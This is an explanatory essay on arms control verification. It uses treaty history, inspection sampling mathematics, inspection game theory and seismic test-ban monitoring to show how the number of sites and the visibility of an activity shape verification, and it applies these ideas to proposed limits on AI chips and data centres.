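# How the number of sites and the visibility of an activity affect arms control verification, from missiles to AI chips

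## What does it take to verify an arms limit?

In arms control agreements, states promise to limit weapons or the activities behind them. An agreement might cap the number of long-range missiles each side deploys, ban nuclear test explosions, or restrict what a country does with its uranium. Verification means gathering evidence about a party's activities and using it to judge whether the party is complying. The difficulty depends largely on how many sites have to be checked and how easily the limited activity can be detected from a distance.

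In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union verified their first agreements on strategic weapons only from outside each other's territory, chiefly by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, introduced on-site inspections. START in 1991 and New START in 2010 extended inspections to intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. New START has since expired with nothing to replace it (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Separately, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors civil nuclear energy to check that states without nuclear weapons do not turn reactor material into bombs.

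### From definition to judgment

Verifying an arms limit involves, in rough order, defining the limit, declaring what falls under it, monitoring from outside, inspecting on site, resolving doubts, and judging compliance.

Verification starts with defining the treaty's terms, because verifiers have to know whether the treaty permits what they have detected. *Verification and the New START Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls this point underestimated. Drafters do not always define their terms. START banned "concealment measures" but exempted "concealment practices" at missile bases without defining either term, and New START repeated the provision, according to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee's assessment of New START.

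The definition also determines whether verifiers count sites, items or activities. For land-based missiles, a freeze on new silos means counting sites, which are large, fixed and visible to satellites. A cap on missiles means counting items, which crews can move or keep under a roof. A ban on test launches means counting activities; a launch is over in minutes, but radar can track the flight. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, negotiators counted launchers rather than warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attributes this to what satellites could see. They could in principle detect launchers, while counting warheads required on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. According to Mayhew and colleagues, negotiators chose launchers because they worried about surprise attack, and a warhead in storage cannot be used in one. Both reasons probably mattered.

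Next, each party declares what it has. Under New START, both countries had 45 days to set up a database giving the location and serial number of every missile and heavy bomber. They refreshed it every six months, reported most changes within five days, and gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Places on such a list are called declared sites, and a place that holds items the treaty limits but is not on the list is an undeclared site. The declaration lets inspectors compare a list with what they find instead of conducting an open-ended search.

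States monitor each other from outside with what treaties call national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars, seismometers and other remote sensors. Parties usually promise not to interfere with this monitoring, and sometimes help with it. START, for example, let each side ask the other to park bombers or mobile launchers in the open for six hours so that satellites could count them. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that the same pictures can be used to aim missiles, which is one reason Soviet negotiators so often treated proposals for more openness as espionage. It also did not help that, as the study found, treaties that defined a "new type" of missile in detail never defined national technical means.

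On-site inspections let people check what sensors cannot detect. An inspection at a New START missile base went roughly as follows. The inspectors named the base they wanted to visit, and within an hour the host had to stop moving treaty-limited items out of it. The hosts then told the inspectors where each missile was and how many warheads it carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts showed them how many warheads it actually carried. Even a visit that finds no violations covers only one place at one time, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) cautions, and the inspected state, being sovereign, has to consent to every element in advance.

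States therefore bargain over an inspection quota, which is either a fixed number of visits per period or a share of the sites. According to *Close the Verification Gap* in The Moscow Times, START's 28 inspections had to cover 70 facilities and New START's 18 had to cover 35. The number of Russian facilities had fallen faster than the quota, so inspections per site rose from 0.4 to just over 0.5, which critics who looked only at the quota missed. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice, possibly at an undeclared site, when it suspects a violation.

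Parties to a treaty take doubts about compliance to a standing commission. Over 15 years, START's commission produced 55 agreements and 40 joint statements. The disputes were about procedures and locations, not about how many missiles anyone had, and the U.S. Senate committee thought most lapses were probably meant to save money. Under the INF Treaty, each side accused the other of violations, the commission failed to settle the matter, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

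Compliance can be hard to judge even with good data. Suppose inspectors open a missile declared to carry three warheads and find five. If no missile of that type should carry more than three, they can reasonably infer deceit. But if other missiles of the same type legitimately carry five, one discrepancy may be a clerical error, and only repeated discrepancies would suggest systematic deceit. Violations then require a response, which researchers at Deep Cuts, an arms control project, consider probably the weakest part of the process, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

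### Correct declarations and complete ones

A party can cheat on its declaration by misstating what is at the sites it lists or by leaving sites out. Checking for misstatements tests the declaration's correctness, and checking for omissions tests its completeness. People often confuse the two because a visit that finds everything in order feels like reassurance about both.

Iraq showed that checking what a state declares does not establish that the declaration is complete. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated, in practice, on declared material at declared facilities. Iraq also ran a clandestine weapons programme, which even careful inspection of those facilities could not have revealed. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. Inspectors also had to check completeness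 in South Africa, which had dismantled its weapons voluntarily. South Africa gave the IAEA access "any time, anywhere", which let inspectors reconstruct the history of the programme.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record across nuclear agreements and found the same split. The older IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though other countries discovered those weapons programmes, or their owners abandoned them, before they had produced a weapon. The strongest systems for non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits and test bans have had no known major failure. Cold War hawks liked to remark that nobody had ever found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. SIPRI rightly dismisses the remark as a tautology, but any such track record is still biased because it leaves out violations that stayed hidden. Evidence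 can prove a violation but can't prove that there are none anywhere, so verification can only establish completeness to some degree.

Having more sites mainly makes it harder to check that a declaration is correct. Each additional declared site is another place where the list may be wrong, and a fixed quota of inspections must cover more of them, although a random sample can still expose widespread cheating without a visit to every site. Low visibility mainly makes it harder to check that the declaration is complete. If an activity gives off a signature, an observable trace such as heat or seismic waves, remote sensors can search a whole country for it. Without a signature, an undeclared site could be almost any building, and extra visits to declared sites do little to find it.

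The number of sites mainly affects how hard it is to check that a declaration is correct, and visibility mainly affects how hard it is to check that it is complete, but each factor also affects the other task. A satellite that can see silos can also check the declared number of silos without an inspector. A country with thousands of legitimate factories can more easily hide an illegitimate one. Serial numbers also let a check of correctness turn up evidence of incompleteness, because a missile at a declared base whose number is not in the database suggests that the declaration left something out.

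Arms control has involved concern about undeclared weapons as well as checks on declared ones. When the Senate considered START in 1992, Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, testified that his agencies would have difficulty counting Russian warheads and mobile missiles that were not deployed. These were hard to see by satellite, and the worry was about undeclared ones. Mayhew and colleagues write that arms control is primarily concerned with declared weapons, while non-proliferation looks for undeclared activities. That is a fair description of where inspectors spent their time, but it separates the two fields too sharply.

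### How much verification is enough

No agreement is 100 percent verifiable, so the usual standard is that a party should be able to detect a significant violation early enough to respond to it. The best-known wording comes from Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, who defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988. If the Soviets exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", he said, the United States wanted to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny them the benefit. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze conceded some missiles might stay hidden in the expanses of the Soviet Union.

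The idea is older than Nitze. President Nixon instructed his SALT delegation to seek limits that were "adequately verifiable", and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law. The House had proposed "effective", but the Senate rejected that word as more ambiguous. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, "adequate" meant that US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the country to respond effectively. Reagan's officials replaced "adequate" with "effective", which they presented as a tougher test, and SIPRI reported that the old definition had been abandoned. Nitze then defined "effective" in almost the same words as the old definition of "adequate". By 1988, the test itself had changed much less than the amount of on-site inspection the Soviets would accept.

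The case for the standard is that a country that cheats faces what Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, called a "double bind". It could hide only violations too small to matter militarily, because larger ones would be detected. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, made the same argument about the INF Treaty, saying the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force".

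Others thought this standard was too lenient, because a country may commit small violations to test whether the other side will insist on compliance. James Baker, secretary of state during the START negotiations, therefore added a requirement to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk, as Ford (2009) recounts in *FMCT Verification*. But monitors who must detect small violations have to look more closely everywhere, and they will flag more permitted activities as possible violations.

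Brown's argument also depends on large arsenals. Ten percent of 4,000 warheads is 400, which would hardly upset a balance between states that keep thousands. Ten percent of 100 is only 10, but Mayhew and colleagues think that each hidden warhead matters more as stockpiles shrink. In a world without nuclear weapons, one or two could be decisive. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, concluded in 1961 that inspection must increase as arsenals shrink. SIPRI objects that arsenals grew after 1961 and demands for verification grew with them. Both can be right, because Wiesner assumed a constant level of distrust, while in practice distrust rose with the arsenals.

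The standard therefore does not set a required chance of detection, which depends on what a state could gain or lose by cheating. Suppose a state gains G from a violation that stays hidden and loses C if the other side catches it. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating benefits the state on average only when (1 − p)G is larger than pC, so deterrence needs p above G/(G + C). That means a chance above 50 percent if C equals G, but only above 10 percent if C is nine times G. Real governments do not decide this mechanically, and G and C are guesses about politics and military planning, such as how hostile the other side is and what one could do in reply. The U.S. Senate committee reasoned this way about New START. It judged that Russia had little to gain from cheating because the United States could quickly load more warheads onto its own missiles, and that up to ten inspections a year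 would build confidence within a few years if they found no violations.

This also explains why one government can judge a treaty verifiable when its predecessor did not. The Bush administration concluded that nobody could effectively verify a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The Obama administration accepted a negotiating mandate that required effective verification. It did not at first explain where its predecessor had gone wrong, as Ford complained in 2009. A generation earlier, SIPRI had observed that arguments about verification are very often stand-ins for arguments about military doctrine and about whether to have arms control at all.

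### The units of a limit on AI

Some researchers now propose international limits on AI, and most of the proposals that a verifier could check concern computing hardware. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, and a data centre is a building that houses such chips with their power supply and cooling. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Its size can be measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed, which equals the number of chips times the operations each one actually completes per second times the duration in seconds. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia. A compute threshold is the amount of FLOP, or the size of a chip cluster, above which a rule applies. In the terms used for missiles,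 the data centre is the site, the chip is the item and the training run is the activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* presents computing power as promising to verify because it is physical and measurable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy, and because it comes from few suppliers. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

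## How does the number of sites change the number of inspections needed?

The number of inspections an agreement needs depends mostly on the share of sites that violate it, and much less on the total number of sites. If only one site violates the agreement, inspectors must visit nearly every site to be confident of finding it, so ten times as many sites require ten times as many visits. If a tenth of the sites violate it, 22 visits give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one violator, even if there are a million sites.

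### The sampling formula

Suppose a party has declared N sites, r of them violate the agreement, and inspectors pick n sites at random and visit each one once. Assume for now that a visit to a violating site always exposes the violation. The detection probability P, the chance of finding at least one violating site, is then

P = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of different ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(N, n) possible sets of n sites, and random selection makes them all equally likely. A set that misses every violation contains only compliant sites. There are N − r of those, so C(N − r, n) sets miss everything. Dividing one number by the other gives the chance of failure, and subtracting that from 1 gives P. If n is larger than N − r, there are too few compliant sites to fill the sample, and detection is certain. Statisticians call the underlying distribution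 hypergeometric. The IAEA (1982), in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, uses it to work out how many containers of nuclear material inspectors should check.

For example, if two of 20 sites are in violation and inspectors visit 14, they fail only if both violating sites are among the six they skip. The chance of that is 6/20 × 5/19, or about 8 percent, so P is about 92 percent. With 13 visits, P would be just under 89 percent, so inspectors need 14 visits to have at least a 90 percent chance.

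If only one site violates, the formula reduces to P = n/N. The table gives the smallest number of visits that makes P at least 90 percent.

| Sites on the list (N) | One site violates | Five sites violate | A tenth of the sites violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| 100 | 90 | 37 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 369 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 3,690 | 22 |

When the number of violating sites stays fixed, the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the total number of sites. With five violating sites instead of one, inspectors need fewer visits, but they still have to visit more than a third of a long list to have a 90 percent chance of finding a violation. When the number of violating sites grows in proportion to the total, the number of inspections needed levels off. If one in ten sites is in violation, for example, each new visit has at least a one-in-ten chance of finding a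 violation as long as earlier visits found none. The chance that 22 visits in a row all miss is therefore at most 0.9 to the power of 22, which is just under 10 percent. With more than a handful of violating sites, a 90 percent chance of detection takes roughly 2.3 × N/r visits and a 95 percent chance takes roughly 3 × N/r, where N is the total number of sites and r is the number of violating sites. Both formulas slightly overestimate the visits needed.

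Nobody knows in advance how many sites are in violation (r), so whoever designs the inspections has to decide on the smallest violation worth catching. The old argument about which violations are "militarily significant" is about the same choice. Sampling saves many inspections if cheating matters only on a large scale, but almost none if a single hidden workshop would be a disaster, because r is then 1.

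For nuclear material, the number of inspections depends partly on how much each container holds. If a state must divert an amount M and each item holds x, it has to empty at least M/x items. The IAEA manual gives the approximate number of items to check as n = N(1 − β^(x/M)), where N is the total number of items and β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. In one of its examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the amount to detect is 1,500 kilograms. The state would have to empty 75 items, and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching it if they check 470 items, or 4 percent. In another, a store has 360 items with 0.375 kilograms of plutonium each, and the amount to detect is 8 kilograms. The state would have to empty about 21 items, and inspectors must check 48, or 13 percent, for the same chance of catching it. The store has a thirty-third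 as many items as the plant but needs a tenth as many checks. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the approximation exceeds the exact answer by at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards.

### Splitting a violation

A party that can hide a violation at one site has a good reason not to spread it over several. With 50 random inspections among 1,000 sites, inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding a single violating site. If the party spreads the same violation over twenty sites, inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. Physical limits are usually what force a party to spread out, such as how much material fits in a container or how much work fits in a building.

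A cheat might also spread a diversion over different kinds of items so that no single group is missing much. The IAEA manual proves that this does not help against its sampling plan. If the state takes an amount M_k from each group k, and the amounts add up to M, the chance that inspectors find nothing in group k is β^(M_k/M). The chance that they find nothing anywhere is the product of these probabilities, which is β because the exponents add up to 1. In the manual's example, a state takes 400 kilograms of uranium from one group, 1,000 from another and 100 from a third. The inspectors would miss these with probabilities of 45, 14 and 81 percent, but they would miss all three only 4.9 percent of the time, against the plan's target of 5 percent.

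The proof relies on the assumption that inspectors who check a falsified item always notice.

### Inspections that miss

Suppose a visit to a violating site exposes the violation only with probability q. The sample may contain any number i of violating sites, and inspectors overlook all of them with probability (1 − q)^i. Averaging over i gives

P = 1 − Σ [C(r, i) × C(N − r, n − i) / C(N, n)] × (1 − q)^i

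where the sum runs over every possible i. With a single violating site this is just P = q × n/N. If q is 80 percent, visiting every site on the list gives an 80 percent chance of detection, and no number of single visits can do better. With many violating sites, extra visits can make up for poor ones. If a tenth of 1,000 sites violate and each visit works only half the time, inspectors need about 45 visits instead of 22.

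Imperfect inspections also weaken the case for hiding everything in one place. Splitting a violation across sites makes inspectors more likely to visit an affected site but leaves less to see at each one. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this tradeoff for nuclear material. To keep false alarms rare, inspectors flag an item only if its measured content differs from the declared content by more than three times the instrument's typical error. Because the state chooses how many items to tamper with, the paper calculates the detection probability for each possible number and reports the lowest.

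An invented but realistic enrichment plant, with 1,800 cylinders of uranium in three groups, illustrates this. The diversion that inspectors are least likely to detect combines two opposite methods. The state takes 59.8 kilograms of uranium-235 by almost emptying one enriched cylinder, which holds 60 kilograms. Inspectors check 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8 percent chance of picking that one. The state gets the rest by taking about 4 tonnes of depleted uranium, with a 2.6 percent chance of detection. Taking all 4 tonnes from one cylinder would raise that chance to 4.1 percent. The figures imply that the state does better by taking about 0.3 percent from each of a couple of hundred cylinders, which is less than the typical error of even the best instrument. The overall chance of detection is 11.2 percent.

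The 1982 proof that spreading a diversion over groups gains nothing no longer holds when measurement error can mask small losses. Bevill and colleagues point out that the worst case across several groups can never be better for the inspectors than the worst case within one. In arms control more generally, concentrated violations are harder to find if they would be obvious to anyone who visits the site, but not necessarily if they could be mistaken for normal variation.

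### Repeated rounds

If a violation persists and inspectors draw a fresh random sample every year, they detect it by year t with probability 1 − (1 − P)^t, where P is the chance of detecting it in a single year. If P is 5 percent, the chance of detection is 23 percent after five years and 40 percent after ten, and it takes 45 years to reach 90 percent. If P is 65 percent, the chance is 87 percent after two years and over 95 percent after three. Repeating inspections helps a plan that was already fairly good, but it does little for a weak one if the violation can do its damage within a few years.

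Inspectors could speed this up by not revisiting any site until they have visited them all. With 50 visits a year among 1,000 sites, they would have a 90 percent chance of finding a single violating site within 18 years instead of 45. But the state could move the violation to a site the inspectors had just left, knowing they would not return until they had visited all the others.

The formula for repeated rounds also assumes that every miss is due to chance. If each visit has an 80 percent chance of exposing a violation, two visits have a 96 percent chance, but only if the second still has an 80 percent chance after the first fails. If inspectors missed the violation because it was behind a well-built false wall, they will probably miss it again, and the combined chance stays near 80 percent.

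### How much detection deters

Inspectors can settle for less than a 90 percent chance of catching a violation if that still deters a government from committing one. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines as models of an inspector checking a party that may have an interest in breaking its obligations. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work on these games in the early 1960s.

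In the simplest version, a state gains g from undetected cheating and loses L if caught, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection, P, exceeds the deterrence threshold g/(g + L). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that above this threshold compliance is the state's only equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

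If a violator loses three times as much when caught as it gains from undetected cheating (L = 3g), inspections deter cheating once the chance of detection exceeds 25 percent. On a list of 1,000 sites, deterring a violation at a single site takes 251 visits, whereas a 90 percent chance of detecting it takes 900. Deterring a violation spread over twenty sites takes 15 visits. If the agreement allows 50 visits, cheating at one site has an expected value of 0.8g and spreading the same violation over twenty sites has an expected value of −1.6g, so the inspections deter only the spread-out violation.

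This comparison assumes that the state gains no more from twenty sites than from one. If each site instead adds a gain of g and the loss stays at 3g, cheating at twenty sites is worth about 5.2g on average, even though inspectors would catch it about two-thirds of the time. Deterring it would require a detection probability of 87 percent, which would take almost 100 visits. A larger violation is easier to find but can also be more tempting, and the formula for P accounts only for the first effect.

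Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call an inspection system effective if the inspected party's equilibrium strategy is to comply, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. By this standard of efficiency, increasing the number of visits from 251 to 900 in the example wastes 649 visits. That standard seems too strict for real agreements, where a government also wants to know about violations it has failed to deter.

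False alarms raise the threshold. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability α, and a false accusation lowers the state's payoff by f. The expected payoff from complying is then −αf instead of 0, and P has to exceed (g + αf)/(g + L). With L = 3g, f = g and false alarms in a tenth of cases, the threshold rises only from 25 to 27.5 percent. False alarms also harm the inspector, and Avenhaus describes the problem this causes. An inspector who was sure that a state would comply would prefer not to inspect it, and the state could then cheat without being caught. If both sides choose independently, there is therefore no equilibrium in which the state always complies.

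His solution is for the inspector to announce the inspection plan in advance and credibly commit to it. This plan gives the probabilities but not the names of the sites. The inspector picks the false alarm rate at which cheating is no longer worthwhile, so compliance becomes an equilibrium. A treaty with fixed inspection rights does roughly this, because it commits inspectors to checking states that nobody suspects. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, announcing the plan makes little difference when false alarms cannot happen.

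Officials have often complained that this kind of analysis insults states by assuming they might break a treaty they have just ratified. Avenhaus replies that analysts can show that compliance is a state's best choice only by working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Weighting inspections by risk

So far every site has had the same chance of a visit, which wastes inspections if cheating would be worth much more at some sites than at others. Suppose any one of 1,000 sites could hide a violation. At 100 of them, a cheater would gain as much as it would lose if caught, so deterrence requires a 50 percent chance of a visit. At the other 900, it would gain only a ninth as much, so a 10 percent chance is enough. Inspectors can deter cheating at all the sites with about 140 visits, 50 to the first group and 90 to the second. Giving every site a 50 percent chance would take 500.

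The less valuable sites still need some visits. If inspectors spent all their time on the 100 valuable sites, a state could cheat at any of the other 900 without risk. Avenhaus reports that in arms control models with several groups of sites, inspectors do best by putting more effort where a state gains more from cheating, and that cheating also concentrates there.

The IAEA manual weights its samples by the amount of material in each item, because a cheat needs fewer large items than small ones to obtain the same amount. In its example of a uranium fuel plant, inspectors check 470 of the 12,000 items that hold 20 kilograms each and 475 of the 47,760 items that hold 5 kilograms each. The second group has about four times as many items but gets almost the same number of checks. Across all seven groups in the plant, inspectors check 994 of 67,730 items, or 1.5 percent.

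The manual also derives the samples by treating inspection as a game, in which the state picks the items that are hardest to catch and the inspector chooses samples to limit that advantage. The two largest samples are then 479 and 477 instead of 470 and 475, so a rule designed for simplicity is also close to the best available against a clever opponent.

Weighting becomes political when the groups are countries. For a single state, a detection probability can replace guesses about its gains and losses, because some probability will deter it. For several states with different incentives, no common probability can replace those guesses. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators tried to find one anyway, and that the statistician Carl Bennett said they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification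 resources* (2011) models the division of inspections among states as a game with many players. This approach is sound in theory but politically difficult, because an international agency would have to write down which of its members it thinks have most to gain from cheating.

### When to inspect

Inspectors also have to decide when to inspect. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a year that ends with a thorough inspection, which finds any violation. There is also one extra inspection after the first, second or third quarter. A violation can begin at the start of any quarter, and the state wants it to last as long as possible. Without the extra inspection, it could last twelve months. If the extra inspection always comes after the first quarter, the state can start just after it and continue for nine months. If it always comes at mid-year, the violation can last at most six.

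The best plan is to choose the inspection date at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the three dates. A violation then lasts five and a half months on average, whether it starts in January, April or July. That is only two weeks shorter than if inspectors always came at mid-year, and the advantage disappears if the state can watch what the inspectors do before deciding whether to start. Unpredictable timing helps much less here than unpredictable choice of sites. If inspectors published a list of the 50 sites they would visit this year, the state would be free to cheat at the other 950.

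The plan's three probabilities are optimal whether or not the state intends to cheat, so the inspector can use them without estimating g and L, which governments know only roughly. The state's choice still depends on those values. It will comply if it would lose more from getting caught than it would gain from five and a half months of undetected cheating.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends the analysis to many periods and a fixed stock of inspections. The state can see when inspections take place, and it may cheat repeatedly. The abstract gives the example of a series of thefts that together supply enough nuclear material for a bomb. The inspector's best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many thefts have already succeeded. If the inspector commits to this strategy, the state complies as long as inspections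 remain. An inspector with an annual quota, as in the missile treaties, should therefore be wary of using up the last visit early.

### Where the assumptions fail

In practice, inspections are often less random than the formula assumes. Avenhaus tested a simple game-theory model against ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In the model, inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, so if the fine is twenty times the fare, they should check one passenger in twenty. Munich's figures were close to this. The model also predicts that fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors and get away before the check. States can also get advance warning, because inspectors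 need visas, flights and escorts.

The formula also assumes that the evidence of a violation is still at the site when the inspectors arrive. If the host can move it between the announcement and the visit, q falls, and if the violation is at a single site, P falls in the same proportion. This is a reason to give short notice and to have rules that freeze movement at the chosen site.

The most damaging assumption is that the list of sites is complete. N counts only declared sites, so if the violation is at an undeclared site, r and P are both zero even if inspectors visit every site on the list. A state that means to cheat will compare the risks of using a declared site and a secret one. Suppose inspectors visit 18 of 20 declared sites, which gives them a 90 percent chance of catching a violation at one of them, while other countries have a 10 percent chance of discovering a secret site. The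 state can then limit its risk to 10 percent by cheating at the secret site. If it would lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, deterring it would take a 25 percent risk. Visiting the last two declared sites would not raise the risk at the secret site.

Inspecting the declared sites still helps, because it forces the state to build a secret one with its own equipment, staff and power supply. But once cheating is more likely to be caught at a declared site than at a secret one, further visits to declared sites add nothing to deterrence unless secret sites are much more expensive. The IAEA ran into this problem in Iraq. According to Baker, inspectors now look for undeclared nuclear facilities largely by investigating tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies. Whether the agencies have a tip depends on how much of the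 activity can be noticed from outside.

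## How does the visibility of an activity change what must be inspected?

If sensors can detect an activity from a distance, inspectors only have to visit places where a sensor has picked up something suspicious. How many visits this saves depends mostly on how often the sensors flag something innocent. Nuclear test bans are the best-documented example. A country can dig a test shaft almost anywhere, so inspectors have no list of possible sites to sample.

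### Detectability as a curve

Detectability is the probability that a given monitoring effort notices an activity of a given size. It rises with both size and effort, so a single number cannot describe it. In 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts the estimates those scientists discussed. The table shows the chance that each network would detect an underground event and establish whether it was an explosion. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

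| Network | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing seismographs | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 160–170 control posts (British proposal) | small | 90% | over 90% |
| About 650 stations (American study) | 90% | over 90% | over 90% |

By these estimates, catching explosions a fifth as large took about four times as many stations.

A detection threshold is the test size at which the probability on such a curve reaches a chosen level, often 90 percent. In the first row the threshold is 20 kilotons, but the network would have detected a 5-kiloton test half the time. A government planning a test just under the threshold would therefore run a considerable risk of being detected.

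Analysts can measure part of the curve without setting off any bombs. NORSAR (2002), a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, scaled recordings of past events down to magnitude 3.0 or 3.5 and inserted them into the real data for 10 September 2001. Checking whether the system finds these planted events tests how sensitive it is amid real noise.

### Signature and background noise

The signature of an underground explosion is the seismic waves it sends through the rock, but a seismometer also records wind, traffic and distant earthquakes. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the standard detector separates signals from noise. It divides the average strength of the ground motion over a short window by the average over a long one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set value. With a lower value, the detector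 catches weaker signals but also registers more noise.

An array of instruments can detect weaker signals than a single instrument can, because the signals add up while much of the noise cancels out. With n instruments, the detectable signal can be up to √n times weaker. Sixteen instruments could in theory detect signals four times weaker, a gain of 0.6 units on the magnitude scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in amplitude. The gain in practice is somewhat smaller.

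Even a clear signal at one seismic station is weak evidence of a nuclear test. In September 1957 the United States set off the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada named Rainier. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected it. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a seismogram from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that this seismogram showed numerous signals of similar size within 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as strong as Rainier's.

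Analysts look for signals at several stations that fit one source. Kitov set his detector to register about one signal a minute at each station, or 1,440 a day. He then required signals from different stations to fit a common time and place, which left 30 possible events in three days of data from the region around Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site.

The next step is to decide whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call this kind of problem distinguishability and have applied the concept to arms control in general. In 1958 the experts accepted only one criterion for telling the two apart, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. Noise easily hides this small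 first movement, so identifying an event takes a stronger signal than detecting it. Around 1960, a new array in Oklahoma appeared able to detect a one-kiloton explosion more than 2,000 miles away, but it could reliably identify explosions only from about five kilotons. Someone has to go and inspect the events between those two sizes.

### How false alarms turn into inspections

Suppose that one of 10,000 candidate places is in violation. A sensor flags a violating place with probability s = 90 percent, its sensitivity, and an innocent place with probability α = 1 percent, its false-alarm rate. It will then flag about 100 innocent places. The chance that a flagged place is guilty is

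s / (s + (N − 1)α) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9 percent

where N is the number of candidate places. A better chance of catching the violator hardly helps, because even with a sensitivity of 100 percent the result is only 1 percent. A lower false-alarm rate helps a great deal. If α is 0.01 percent, the sensor flags about one innocent place, and the chance that a flagged place is guilty rises to 0.9/1.9, or 47 percent.

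To follow up every flag, inspectors need about 100 visits with the first sensor and about two with the second. Under a quota of seven visits, they would find the violation about 6 percent of the time with the first sensor and 90 percent of the time with the second. Even the first sensor helps a lot, since seven random visits among 10,000 places would find the violation 0.07 percent of the time. But it also flags about 100 places when nobody is cheating, and the host has to open all of them to foreign inspectors who find nothing.

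Monitors can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, though they will then miss some real violations, or by requiring two different sensors to agree. If two independent sensors each have a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, both will flag a place with a violation 81 percent of the time and a place without one 0.01 percent of the time. The improvement is smaller if the same innocent activity triggers both sensors, as a mining blast might trigger two seismometers.

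In a test ban, the candidates are events rather than places, and N is the number of earthquakes and industrial blasts each year that are large enough to resemble a forbidden test. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common at each step down in magnitude. To catch tests one magnitude smaller without increasing the number of suspicious events, monitors therefore need a false-alarm rate about ten times lower.

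### Three inspections or seven

After the 1958 conference, negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued for nearly five years about how many unidentified events there would be and how many of them outsiders could inspect. The Soviet Union saw inspections as a cover for spying. The United States and Britain at first wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, and later offered a quota of inspections.

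| Year | Estimated unidentified events a year | Yearly inspections in the Soviet Union sought by the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 20 to 100 on all continents, equivalent to 5 kilotons | all suspicious events |
| 1959 | 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, equivalent to 5 kilotons | all suspicious events |
| 1960 | about 67 in the Soviet Union, magnitude 4.75 or more | 20 |
| 1962 | 10 to 15 in the Soviet Union, magnitude 4.75 or more | 12 to 20, then 8 to 10 |
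| 1963 | no new estimate | 7 |

The 1960 estimate follows from the American proposal, which set the quota at 30 percent of unidentified events, or an expected total of about 20 inspections.

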